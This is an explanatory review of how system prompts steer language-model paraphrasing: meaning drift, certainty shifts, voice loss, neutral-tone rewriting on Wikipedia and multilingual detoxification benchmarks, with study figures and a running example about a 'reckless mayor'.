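# Controlling paraphrases by language models through system prompts: style rules, output formats and how they fail

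## What does a system prompt for paraphrasing ask of a model?

A system prompt is a block of instructions that a developer places before a conversation with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Users seldom see it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes system prompts as guidelines that last through a conversation and take precedence over what the user types. Developers write them for customer service, coding assistants and paraphrasing. A news site or a research group, for example, sends the model one passage after another and wants each paraphrased under the same rules: keep the facts, stay neutral, avoid certain phrases, answer in the language of the passage, and return the result in a format that other software can read.

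### What counts as a paraphrase

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as two units of language, from phrases up to whole documents, that carry the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. A model asked to paraphrase a source text therefore has to change the wording while keeping the meaning. According to the annotation guidelines in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), identical wording lies at one extreme of a continuum, with non-paraphrase at the other, and always preserves the sense. The two requirements conflict because any rewording risks changing the meaning.

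Small changes can badly distort a sentence's meaning. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do", one of Wahle's examples, reverses the advice. Some substitutions preserve meaning only in certain contexts. "Nightclub" can replace "club" only if "club" doesn't mean a sports club. "My dog is sick" can replace "My chihuahua is sick", because "my" already identifies the animal, but "dogs" can't replace "chihuahuas" in a sentence about someone who dislikes chihuahuas, because that person may like other dogs.

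Researchers have never agreed on how much a paraphrase may change the original. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature and sorts 25 paraphrasing tasks into those that require exactly the same meaning and those that accept a similar meaning. Positive reframing, in the looser group, turns "This was a bland dish" into a remark that the cook has made much tastier ones. Even the strict group allows some loss of meaning. Its example of simplification reduces a man who settled in London and devoted himself "chiefly to practical teaching" to a man who lived in London and was a teacher, which drops "chiefly" and "practical". *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) uses the looser notion of a "quasi-paraphrase", which is only approximately equivalent to the original. The instruction "paraphrase this" therefore doesn't specify how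 much change is allowed, and most of the text in a good paraphrasing prompt is there to specify it.

### What the paraphrases are for

One use of paraphrasing is to produce training data. A model trained on a single wording of a fact often fails to retain it, so engineers have another model restate the documents several times. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on texts about 24 invented companies. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 13.6 percent of the test questions correctly after training on the original texts, and 27.4 percent with a tenfold set of paraphrases. Another language model graded the answers. Errors in the paraphrases can go unnoticed, because training reinforces a wrong revenue figure as strongly as a right one.

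Audits of language models also use paraphrases, because a model can respond differently to two wordings of one question. *All or None* (2024) gives the example of "Is the text written in English?" and "Was the previous text written in English or not?". An audit with one wording per question may therefore measure the effect of the wording. To address this, Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Language Gap*, had GPT-4o translate and paraphrase test questions about social bias in six languages. The questions were templates with slots for groups of people. In early trials, some paraphrases switched from plural to singular, so filling the slots with "men" and "women" produced "Is a men better than a women?". A template with two slots and five groups to choose from yields up to ten test questions, and an error like this appears in all of them. A plain instruction to keep the grammatical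 number did not reliably prevent the error. Identifying the number in a separate step and then writing it into the prompt worked much better.

Researchers also use paraphrases to study what happens inside models. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, needed pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording to test whether the same internal features respond to both. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, the researcher may blame the model for a difference that the paraphrase caused. Lee (2025), in *Transforming Questions and Documents for Semantically Aligned Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, instead paraphrased documents to make them easier to find in a search index, but the gains were marginal at best.

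Finally, when a model paraphrases for editing, its output goes to readers. Gohsen and colleagues count copy editing and style adjustment among the tasks that demand identical meaning. If the model drops a "may", it turns a suspicion into an assertion, often under the name of an author who never made it. A stray "Here is your paraphrase", which can stop an automated pipeline, matters less here because an editor can quickly delete it.

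### How the instruction reaches the model

A chat program shows instructions, messages and replies separately, but the model receives them as a single sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library for open models, describes the conversion. The developer's software stores each message's content with a role (system, user or assistant). A template then joins the messages into one string and adds markers that show who is speaking. The software splits this string into tokens (words or pieces of words) for the model to process. For a paraphrasing job, the sequence is usually a system marker, the rules, a user marker, the source text, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

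The chat models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built on the same base model but use different markers, and both perform drastically worse with the wrong set. If the last marker is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, so a paraphraser would add sentences to the source text without rewording any of it.

An older page, Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, adds that language models have no built-in handling of roles. A model learns to give the system prompt precedence when developers train it further on conversations in this format. In Hugging Face's demonstration, Zephyr-7B has learned to follow the system message. The message asks it to talk like a pirate, and it answers in pirate talk when the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Experiments are needed to measure how well a model follows the system prompt when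 the user's message or the source text itself conflicts with it.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything before it, and the software draws one. Write c for the whole input (rules, source text and markers) and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the paraphrase. The probability of the complete paraphrase is a product:

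p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At low values, the software nearly always picks the most probable token. Karne used a value of 1, as did Buscemi and colleagues, at which the software samples from the probabilities as the model computed them. Two runs with the same prompt and source text can therefore produce one paraphrase that obeys a rule and one that breaks it.

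A rule in the system prompt is part of c. It makes some tokens more probable and others less, but forbids none of them. To block tokens that would break a formal rule, the developer has to add constrained decoding. Without it, small probabilities of breaking the rule add up over a sentence. If the model assigns 2 percent (an invented figure) to rule-breaking tokens at each of twenty steps, the chance that the whole sentence follows the rule is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 67 percent.

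### The kinds of rules

Paraphrasing prompts place five kinds of constraints, or requirements, on the output: meaning, tone and style, forbidden phrases, the output template (a fixed form for the answer) and the balance of content. Developers who work only in English tend to leave a sixth constraint, the output language, unwritten.

| Requirement | Published wording | Prompt | Who or what can check it |
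|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "sometimes" must not become "often" or "always" | Karne | A reader; a program for names and numbers |
| Tone and style | "Maintain the same tone and style as the original" | Lee | A reader |
| Forbidden phrases | "outbreak" must not become "epidemic" | Karne | A program that searches the text |
| Output template | "Always return only pure JSON" | Lee | A program that parses the output |
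| Balance of content | "You are not afraid to make fair and rational criticisms" | xAI's Grok, in Neumann and colleagues | A reader |
| Output language | "It is CRITICAL to maintain the same language as the sentence" | Buscemi and colleagues | A language-identification program, with some errors |

Karne's prompt is the clearest published example of controlling paraphrases through a system prompt. The rules are in the system prompt, the source sentence is the user message, and the model, Claude Opus 4.6, must return only the paraphrase. Most of the rules are about preserving meaning. Names, numbers and technical terms stay as they are, "he" may not become "she", and a hedged claim must remain hedged to the same degree. Pulivarthi and colleagues also used a system prompt, taken from earlier work, which requires the model to keep every fact, the tone and the approximate length, and to return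 the text as a single string. Buscemi and colleagues put the rules and the source sentence together in one text. Lee's prompt, written for the small model Qwen3-8B, calls for up to ten paraphrases at once and requires the model to check them and discard any with "even a subtle change in meaning".

None of these four prompts contains a plain list of banned phrases, though Karne's line about "epidemic" comes close. None has a rule on balance either, so the table borrows one from Grok's prompt for answering questions. A calm-sounding sentence can still be one-sided, because balance depends on which claims and whose views the text includes, not on its tone. xAI added the Grok line on 12 July 2025, three days after deleting another instruction about politically incorrect claims. As such rules tend to do, it leaves the model to decide what "fair" means.

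A constraint is checkable if a simple program can test whether an output fulfils it. The compliance rate is the share of outputs that do. A program can reliably check for a banned phrase or a JSON object (a standard notation for named fields and their values), apart from details such as spelling variants. Length is just as easy to check. Karne, for example, allows a deviation of 30 percent from the original word count. But developers don't always run these easy checks. In the data of Pulivarthi and colleagues, the original company texts contain 84,800 tokens and the tenfold paraphrased set 396,600. The paraphrases were apparently less than half as long as their sources on average, although the system prompt required about the same length. One of the nine accompanying style instructions was to write a summary, which can explain only part of the gap.

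A program can roughly check whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Karne ran every candidate through one that converts sentences into vectors and measures how close they are. Of 300 English sentences, 97 needed at least one new attempt before the paraphrase was close enough to the original. Native speakers then read the paraphrases that passed and accepted 96 percent without changes. Nearly all their corrections concerned meaning, so the program was a useful filter but missed some errors. The study has no comparable figure for paraphrasing in other languages, because its Serbian and Russian versions are translations of the English paraphrases.

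### A running example

For example, the source text might be "The reckless mayor finally admitted that the so-called reform had failed", and the system prompt might be "Paraphrase the user's text. Keep the meaning. Use a neutral tone and the language of the text. Do not use the phrase 'so-called'. Answer only with a JSON object that has one field, 'paraphrase'." This prompt covers every kind of rule except balance, so the word "neutral" has to cover both tone and balance.

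One possible answer is {"paraphrase": "The mayor acknowledged that the reform had failed."}. It parses, has one field, is in English, avoids the banned phrase and sounds neutral. But it omits the source's description of the mayor as reckless. "Reckless" both describes someone who takes risks without care and condemns them for it. English has no word that keeps the description without the condemnation. "Bold" turns blame into praise, and "risk-taking" loses the carelessness.

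A second answer might put "The reckless mayor eventually conceded that the supposed reform had failed" in the same field. It also passes every mechanical test, and it keeps the meaning far better, including the writer's doubt that the reform deserved its name, which "supposed" conveys without breaking the ban. But it is not neutral. A third answer could read "The mayor, whom the author calls reckless, eventually acknowledged that the reform had failed". This version keeps the judgement of the mayor by attributing it to the author, but the source never spelled out that attribution, and the doubt about the reform is lost.

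An output achieves joint success when it meets every requirement for meaning, language and form. Whether any of the three outputs does so depends on which rule ranks higher. The prompt doesn't specify this, so the user gets whichever output is probable under the model. The published prompts mostly avoid the problem, since Lee and Pulivarthi and colleagues ask for the tone of the original, which would keep "reckless". The rules conflict when a developer wants to change the tone but keep the meaning. The developer then has to state which rule ranks higher, for instance by telling the model to omit the writer's value judgements, or to keep them and attribute them to the writer.

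## Does the paraphrase keep the meaning?

Each of the three paraphrases of the sentence about the mayor kept a different part of its meaning. When a model rewords a text, five things in particular can change. The facts change if a number, a name or the order of events changes. Certainty changes if "may" becomes "will". Attitude changes if the writer's approval or blame disappears, as when a model drops "reckless". Emphasis changes if a minor point moves to the front or acquires a "notably". The writer's voice changes if "gonna" becomes "going to". Here, "drift of meaning" refers to any such change that nobody asked for. It is easy to miss because the result usually reads well.

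*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) proposes testing for some changes in meaning by looking for a situation that the source text permits and the rewrite rules out. Replacing "often" with "always" changes the meaning because "always" rules out exceptions. The test works for facts and certainty but misses most changes of voice. For example, "I cannot stop crying" sounds stiffer than "I can't stop crying", but both are true in the same situations.

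### Paraphrase types

Wahle calls the kinds of change that turn a sentence into a paraphrase "paraphrase types". Some replace a word ("postpone" with "delay"), some change the form of a word ("I am going" to "I go"), and some rebuild the sentence, for instance from active to passive. Combined, they can produce a paraphrase that shares no words with the original, as with "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do". The available types also depend on the language. Chinese verbs have the same form for past, present and future, so a Chinese paraphrase can't change the tense by changing the verb.

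Vahtola, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Instructions on Paraphrase Generation*, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could produce 25 types of paraphrase on request. The system prompt defined one type and gave one to three examples. The user's message asked for English sentence pairs of that type, and the model wrote both sentences of each pair. Four annotators judged the 625 pairs. On average, they accepted 84.7 percent as paraphrases but found the requested type in only 69.6 percent.

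| Requested change | Example | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "started" / "began" | Correct type, meaning kept |
| Negated opposite | "happy" / "not sad" | Correct type, meaning kept according to the annotators |
| Opposite viewpoint | "buy" / "sell" | Often a valid paraphrase of the wrong type, such as "buy" / "be bought" |
| Modality | "finds" / "can find" | Correct type, but the meaning could change |
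| Person for activity | "I love teaching" / "I love teacher" | Mostly wrong in meaning or grammar |

GPT-4 did well on ten of the 25 types, most of them local changes. In six others, more than three quarters of the pairs were paraphrases, but no more than half showed the requested change. The model tended to make a simple substitution instead when the instruction was difficult. When it did follow the instruction, it sometimes lost the meaning. For example, when asked to remove repetition, it shortened "The cat chased the mouse and the dog chased the squirrel" to "The cat chased the mouse and the dog did, too", which means that the dog chased the mouse, not the squirrel.

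Vahtola and colleagues added two, five or ten more examples to the system prompt for three of the hardest types. This did not consistently improve the results, though only one annotator judged them. In some cases, more of the pairs were valid paraphrases but no more of them followed the requested type. A rule about how to reword a text can therefore conflict with the rule to keep its meaning. The percentages may not apply to a paraphrasing service, because GPT-4 Turbo is an old model and could choose sentences that suited the change, whereas a service must paraphrase whatever text it receives.

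### Changes in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, looked only at certainty. They gave five models short, plain requests to paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, then compared each source text with its paraphrase, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that expressed more certainty. If c stands for the certainty a text expresses, the quantity of interest is

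δ = c(paraphrase) − c(source text)

and the study reports how often δ differs from zero. For the scientific findings this happened in 37.5 percent of the paraphrases by GPT-5.4-nano, the best of the five models, and in 64 percent of those by Llama 3.3 70B, the worst. For the radiology sentences the range was 24.3 to 38.3 percent. Across the rewriting tasks in the study, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation, among others, for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. The paraphrase by Qwen3 8B simply attributed the space to the disease.

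Repeated paraphrasing makes the problem worse in the medical texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five rounds, each starting from the previous output.

These rates include slight differences, on which people often disagree. In a check with 129 human annotators, agreement was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LLM judge matched the average human view better than a typical individual annotator did. The rates are a reasonable estimate of how an average reader would compare the two texts, but not a count of clear errors.

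### Changes in essays and stories

Meaning can drift more in longer texts. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. About half of the 55 had the model write little or nothing, and the others relied on it heavily. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among the heavy users than among the people who wrote without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 essays were neutral without a model (an invented figure), about 51 in 100 would be neutral with heavy use. The heavy users also found their essays less creative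 and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

This is weak evidence about paraphrasing, because the model mostly wrote new text. The participants also chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

A second experiment in the same paper is closer to paraphrasing. It used 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT, along with an expert's comments and the students' own second drafts. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku revised the first drafts in response to five requests, including "Revise this essay for grammar." Abdulhai and colleagues converted every draft into an embedding, the kind of vector Karne's check used to compare meanings. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and compared each essay's position before and after revision. The students' own revisions moved the essays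 a short way in various directions, while the models generally moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

Even when asked to edit grammar, a model could change the argument. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready". When Claude edited the grammar, it reversed the premise to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also removed the "perhaps" and wrote that America is "not ready" until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

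But the models in the main experiment received the expert's comments along with the request, and those comments also dealt with claims and evidence. Without the comments, the average shift for grammar edits was between 0.010 and 0.013 on one embedding model's scale. With them, it was about three times as large for Gemini (0.033) and GPT-5-mini (0.042), so the comments probably caused much of the change. The request that the paper labels "minimal" was also less restrictive than its name suggests, since the instruction was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". On a different embedding scale, and without comments, this request shifted the essays by 0.240 for GPT-5-mini and 0.347 for Gemini, compared with 0.051 and 0.039 for grammar edits. A narrow request therefore restrains a model considerably, as long as the rest of the prompt doesn't encourage larger changes.

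*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared three instructions for rewriting personal stories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 first-person accounts averaging 244 words. The models were told to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, or just to rewrite it. When told to preserve the meaning, all three models shifted each of the 13 measures of style in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31 percent and first-person pronouns by 9 percent, while commas rose by 67 percent.

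The study also measured narrative stance, the narrator's position towards the events. It expresses each shift as Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Phrases that look back on events, such as "I now realize" (0.49), and abstract nouns, such as "situation" (0.58), became more common. Clauses about actions and perceptions (−0.31) and causal words such as "because" (−0.47) became rarer. The narrator reflects more but describes and explains less. Part of this is a matter of voice, but losing a "because" can also remove a claim about why something happened.

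The instruction to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the 13 style changes by 32 percent. It almost eliminated the loss of action clauses, but the paraphrases still had more looking back and fewer causal words than the originals. For 100 of the stories, van Nuenen also compared putting the instructions in the system prompt with putting them in the user's message. The pattern of changes was similar (a correlation of 0.82), so moving the instruction to the system prompt is unlikely to solve the problem.

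### How often do people see a changed meaning?

A study of scientific claims had more reassuring results. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b reword claims from research papers and told it not to change the factual content. Four researchers from the team compared 282 rewrites with the originals. They made 391 judgments and rated the meaning as preserved in 81.8 percent of them.

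But the annotators disagreed about which claims had changed. One saw a change in 4.7 percent of cases and another in 32.7 percent. When two annotators judged the same claim, they agreed 78.9 percent of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance because "preserved" was by far the most common answer. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.25. Another measure, which is less sensitive to lopsided answers, was 0.71.

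The 81.8 percent also depends on what went into the sample. In about half of the judgments, the model had only inserted a single word. The share was about 76 percent in the other half, where the model had reworded the whole claim to sound more persuasive or more cautious. Before drawing the cautious examples, the team had removed rewrites with a hedge in front of a number or comparison, such as "roughly 30%". These made up 26.3 percent of the cautious rewrites, and under the annotation guidelines "approximately 20%" is a change from "20%". If all the removed rewrites count as changed, only about 58 percent of the cautious rewrites kept their meaning. However, a model asked to be cautious is likely to add such hedges. They appeared in fewer than 10 percent of the rewrites that only corrected grammar or improved fluency, and nobody annotated those rewrites for meaning.

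### Do the studies conflict?

The studies mostly measure different things. Wu and colleagues tell annotators to ignore tone and emphasis, and to ask whether any evidence could support one version but not the other. Under this rule, "arguably outperforms" means the same as "consistently outperforms". The LLM judge used by Belem and colleagues would probably rate the first phrase as less certain. Van Nuenen counts commas and contractions, which hardly affect either of the other measures. The same rewrite could therefore keep its meaning by one study's measure, lose certainty by another's and lose the writer's voice by the third's.

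Researchers disagree about whether a shift between embeddings shows a change of meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues treat it as one. Using one of the same embedding models, van Nuenen found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between originals and rewrites, compared with 0.22 for random pairs, and concluded that mainly the form had changed. But such a score can miss new claims about a writer's inner life, as one of his own examples shows. A writer described messaging a stranger out of worry, because they loved to keep people happy. Claude, instructed to preserve the voice, added "Something inside me shifted" and gave the writer a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see others doing well. Whether the similarity is high or low, it doesn't show which part of the meaning has changed, so somebody has to read the texts.

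The experiments on certainty, essays, stories and claims all used English texts. They can't tell a developer whether drift is stronger in other languages.

### Why "preserve the meaning" is hard to obey

One reason is that models tend towards polished and confident text by default, and an instruction in the prompt has to counteract that tendency. In the experiment with personal stories, "rewrite" changed the style about as much as "improve" did, so a request for better prose does not fully explain the change. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable token increased the distortion of certainty, mostly by overstating it. Lowering the temperature to get more faithful paraphrases may therefore make them more overconfident.

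The origin of these defaults is uncertain. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect they come from training on human ratings, which may reward text that most people find convincing. But the experiments compare finished models, so they can't separate the effect of this training from that of the original training data.

The instruction is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify which aspects of meaning count. Kaliutau demonstrated this with LLM judges. He changed one qualifier in each of 80 English passages, for instance from "some" to "all" or from "roughly" to "exactly", and a model then reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four LLM judges assessed whether the result preserved the original meaning. Gemma 4 31B wrongly approved 61 of 77 passages, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 60 of 77. In one passage, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" had become "We always mistake familiarity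 for understanding". DeepSeek approved it, with an explanation that described the change as minor.

The judges did much better with a checklist that named qualifications, negation, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and causal claims. Wrong approvals fell to 19 of 80 for Gemma and 1 of 78 for DeepSeek. The test did not include valid paraphrases of whole passages, so the checklist may also lead judges to reject good ones. A model that catches these changes as a judge may still make them when it rewrites. Belem and colleagues tried prompts meant to protect certainty during rewriting, which reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

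How precisely the prompt names an aspect also matters. In van Nuenen's experiment, the instruction to preserve "voice", a vague term, reduced the change in emotional words by about 55 percent but the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15 percent. It limited what the models added more than what they removed. A developer can at least replace "preserve the voice" with rules about what must stay, such as keeping the first person and every "because" and "may". A program can check for those words, though a paraphrase may legitimately replace "because" with "since".

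### The mayor's reform again

In the running example, the source text described a "reckless" mayor who "finally admitted" that the reform had failed, and the first answer was "The mayor acknowledged that the reform had failed". Annotators applying the guidelines of Wu and colleagues could disagree about whether leaving out "reckless" changes the meaning. Under those guidelines, a purely subjective word such as "fantastic" makes no difference to the meaning, and one annotator might put "reckless" in that group. Another might find a change because "reckless" also describes behaviour. If the mayor had always acted with care, the source text would be wrong but the paraphrase could still be right. The missing "finally" is a clearer loss, because it indicated a delay. "Acknowledged" is a good replacement for "admitted", since both words imply that the reform did fail. "Said", which might sound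 more neutral, would leave open whether the mayor was right.

A more exact system prompt would give separate instructions for each part of the meaning: "Keep every event and its timing. Keep each claim as certain as it is in the source. Leave out the writer's judgements of people and policies." A suitable answer would be "The mayor eventually acknowledged that the reform had failed", which keeps the delay and the admission and omits the blame, as instructed. Even this prompt leaves unclear whether to keep the descriptive part of "reckless".

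## Can an instruction set a neutral tone or a chosen style?

In the running example, the system prompt's instruction to use "a neutral tone" can mean at least three things: a flat register, neither chatty nor solemn; no loaded words, such as "reckless", which judge as well as describe; or no insults. Each meaning leads to a different paraphrase of "The reckless mayor finally admitted that the so-called reform had failed".

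| Meaning of "neutral" | Suitable paraphrase | Effect on the writer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Flat register | "The reckless mayor eventually conceded that the supposed reform had failed" | It stays, because "reckless" is ordinary written English |
| No loaded words | "The mayor eventually acknowledged that the reform had failed" | It disappears, along with the doubt about the reform |
| No insult | Either of the above | It may stay, because "reckless" criticises conduct and few readers would call it an insult |

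If the source text contained "that idiot of a mayor", all three readings of "neutral" would require a change. They differ on whether "reckless" must change, so a prompt with only the word "neutral" leaves that choice to the model.

A flat register is probably the easiest of the three to get, since models shift towards it without instruction, as they did in van Nuenen's experiment with personal stories. A relaxed text may come out stiff, though. Most of the research is about loaded words and insults.

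### Loaded words on Wikipedia

Wikipedia requires its volunteer editors to write from a "neutral point of view", which includes not stating opinions as facts and preferring nonjudgmental language. When editors correct a biased sentence, the site keeps both versions, so researchers can compare a model's rewrite with an editor's. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using revisions from 2004 to 2019. The models they tested were current in early 2024, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

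The models first classified sentences as biased or neutral. On a balanced sample of 300 sentences, where guessing would be right half the time, the best combination of model and prompt reached 64 percent accuracy. Neither quoting Wikipedia's policy in the prompt nor adding ten labelled examples made a significant difference. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 83 percent of the sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium tended to label them neutral.

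Many errors came from reacting to single words. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 labelled the sentence biased for stating the opinion "hypocrite" as fact, although the sentence attributed it to the advertisement. A model that makes the same mistake might delete the judgement from "The mayor, whom the author calls reckless".

In the second task, GPT-4 rewrote 200 sentences that editors had already identified as biased. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the words the model removed with the words the editor removed, using two measures:

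recall = words removed by both ÷ words removed by the editor

precision = words removed by both ÷ words removed by the model

GPT-4 removed most of what the editors removed (average recall 0.79), but also much that they had kept (average precision 0.37). Editors changed about 4 words per sentence and GPT-4 about 14, not counting very common words such as "the". The editors mostly deleted words, whereas GPT-4 added more than it removed.

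When the prompt directly requested a rewrite, adding an instruction to change only what was necessary raised precision from 0.37 to 0.47 but lowered recall from 0.77 to 0.67. When the model first had to criticise the sentence and then revise it, recall was higher (0.89) and precision lower (0.29), and adding the instruction again raised precision and lowered recall. A developer who asks for minimal changes should therefore expect more loaded words to remain.

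Low precision doesn't prove that the extra changes were wrong. Each sentence was corrected by only one editor, who could have missed something. In one case, the model removed the word "gimmick", which the editor had kept. Ashkinaze and colleagues also showed rewrites to 147 people in the United States without saying who had written them. The participants chose the model's version as more neutral in about 70 percent of comparisons and as more fluent in 61 percent. But they were ordinary readers, and smoother grammar may have influenced their view of neutrality.

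Some of the extra changes altered the content. In one source sentence, residents of Java "unfortunately" rarely use a certain language, especially because they think it is outdated. The editor changed only "unfortunately". One of GPT-4's versions changed "especially because" to "possibly because", which casts doubt on the explanation. Another replaced the residents' opinion with a vague mention of "changes in linguistic preferences". Neither change makes the sentence more neutral. In a third case, the model replaced "noted", describing a photographer, with a longer phrase saying he was widely recognised, which kept the praise.

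### Does it help to spell out the policy?

A later comparison suggests that examples help more than definitions. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026), in *TSM-BENCH*, needed realistic machine-written Wikipedia edits to test programs that detect such text. To choose a prompt, they had GPT-4o mini neutralise 270 sentences in each of three languages. The shortest prompt only asked for a more neutral sentence. A longer one quoted the policy and listed its principles, and further versions added one to five pairs of biased and corrected sentences. Every prompt told the model to make as few changes as possible and set a maximum number of words. The instruction and the sentence were in the same text, so this did not test system prompts directly.

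The table gives two results for each prompt. The first is BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how much the word sequences in the rewrite overlap with those in the editor's version. The second is the share of rewrites that a trained classifier labelled neutral.

| Language | Bare request | Policy spelled out | Policy and five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.35; 90% | 0.36; 94% | 0.55; 91% |
| Portuguese | 0.41; 86% | 0.40; 88% | 0.55; 91% |
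| Vietnamese | 0.43; 84% | 0.45; 79% | 0.55; 84% |

Spelling out the policy barely changed the overlap with the editors, while five examples raised it in every language, probably because the editors' changes were small. In the English sentences, they deleted 14 percent of the words and added 7 percent on average. The bare request already included "as few changes as possible", but the model could see from the examples how few that was. In the experiment by Vahtola and colleagues, extra examples brought no consistent gain for difficult types of paraphrase. Examples may be better for conveying the size of an edit than for teaching an unfamiliar operation.

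The overlap score can't show that the rewrites became more neutral. A model that changes less ends up closer to the editor's version even if it misses the loaded word, because the editor left most of the sentence unchanged. The classifier is meant to measure neutrality, but it is unreliable. It was right on 73 percent of test sentences in English, 63 percent in Portuguese and 58 percent in Vietnamese, so the differences in the Vietnamese row mean very little.

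### Removing insults

Text detoxification means rewriting an offensive sentence so that it is no longer offensive but still makes its point. It is a kind of text style transfer, which changes the style of a text while keeping its content. For example, a Spanish sentence that uses a vulgar phrase to say the country is going down the drain becomes "Things are going very badly in this country". Much of the work outside English concerns this third meaning of "neutral".

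*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes TextDetox 2025, a competition with 600 test sentences in each of 15 languages. Competitors received 400 training pairs of toxic and rewritten sentences for each of English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic, but none for Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar or Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The task covered only explicit insults and obscenities, not sarcasm or coded hostility.

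The people who wrote the reference answers had instructions to rephrase the offensive part wherever possible, delete it only as a last resort, and skip a sentence if no inoffensive version could keep its content. These instructions would also suit a system prompt. The Japanese annotator went through 3,488 sentences to obtain 600 rewrites, and most of the rejected sentences were nothing but abuse. A system prompt for detoxification therefore needs a rule for such sentences, or the model has to invent a harmless message that the writer never expressed.

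The competition combined tone, meaning and fluency in one joint score. For each sentence,

J = T × M × F

where each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the final score is the average over all sentences. As Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, explain, half of T is a classifier's estimate of how likely the output is to be non-toxic, and the other half compares that estimate with the ones for human rewrites. M measures similarity of meaning using embeddings, with a weight of 0.4 on similarity to the toxic original and 0.6 on similarity to the human rewrite. F comes from a model trained to assess translations, which here compares the output with the human version.

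Because J is a product, a system cannot make up for failure in one respect with success in another. A copy of the insult has a high M but a T close to zero, while a polite sentence on another subject has a high T but an M close to zero. Moderate losses also compound, so three factors of 0.8 (an invented figure) give a J of only 0.51.

### Prompting compared with training

Before that competition, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) had compared the two approaches in German, Spanish and Russian in *SynthDetoxM*. They used open models to rewrite toxic sentences from existing collections and kept the rewrites that scored best on tone and meaning, which gave them 16,000 pairs, including 4,000 in French. They trained mT0-XL, a multilingual model with about 3 billion parameters, on these pairs. Its joint scores were 0.482 in German, 0.470 in Spanish and 0.546 in Russian. Qwen 2.5, the best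 of eight larger models that received only a prompt with ten examples, scored 0.402, 0.443 and 0.428. Human rewrites scored between 0.709 and 0.733.

This comparison favours the trained model, because its training pairs were selected with two of the three measures used in the final score. The third measure, which counted character sequences shared with a human rewrite, was also crude, because a good paraphrase in different words lost points. Mistral Nemo, one of the prompted models, scored 0.286 in German, about the same as copying the insult (0.287).

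TextDetox 2025 used the better measure of fluency and was another test of prompting. In *HF_Detox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, Farid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini with a system instruction and no training. The instruction told the model to find the toxic words, think of neutral synonyms, substitute them, and check that the sentence was fluent and otherwise unchanged. The model was to repeat any sentence that was already harmless. Dang and D'Elia trained Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on human and machine-made pairs. They also gave it step-by-step instructions and three similar examples for each sentence.

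After the competition, the organisers scored the entries again with an LLM judge trained on human preferences, which replaced the measures of tone and meaning. The joint scores for seven of the languages were:

| Language | GPT-4o-mini with a system prompt | Trained Gemma 3 | Human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.846 |
| German | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.930 |
| French | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.724 |
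| Japanese | 0.819 | 0.820 | 0.904 |
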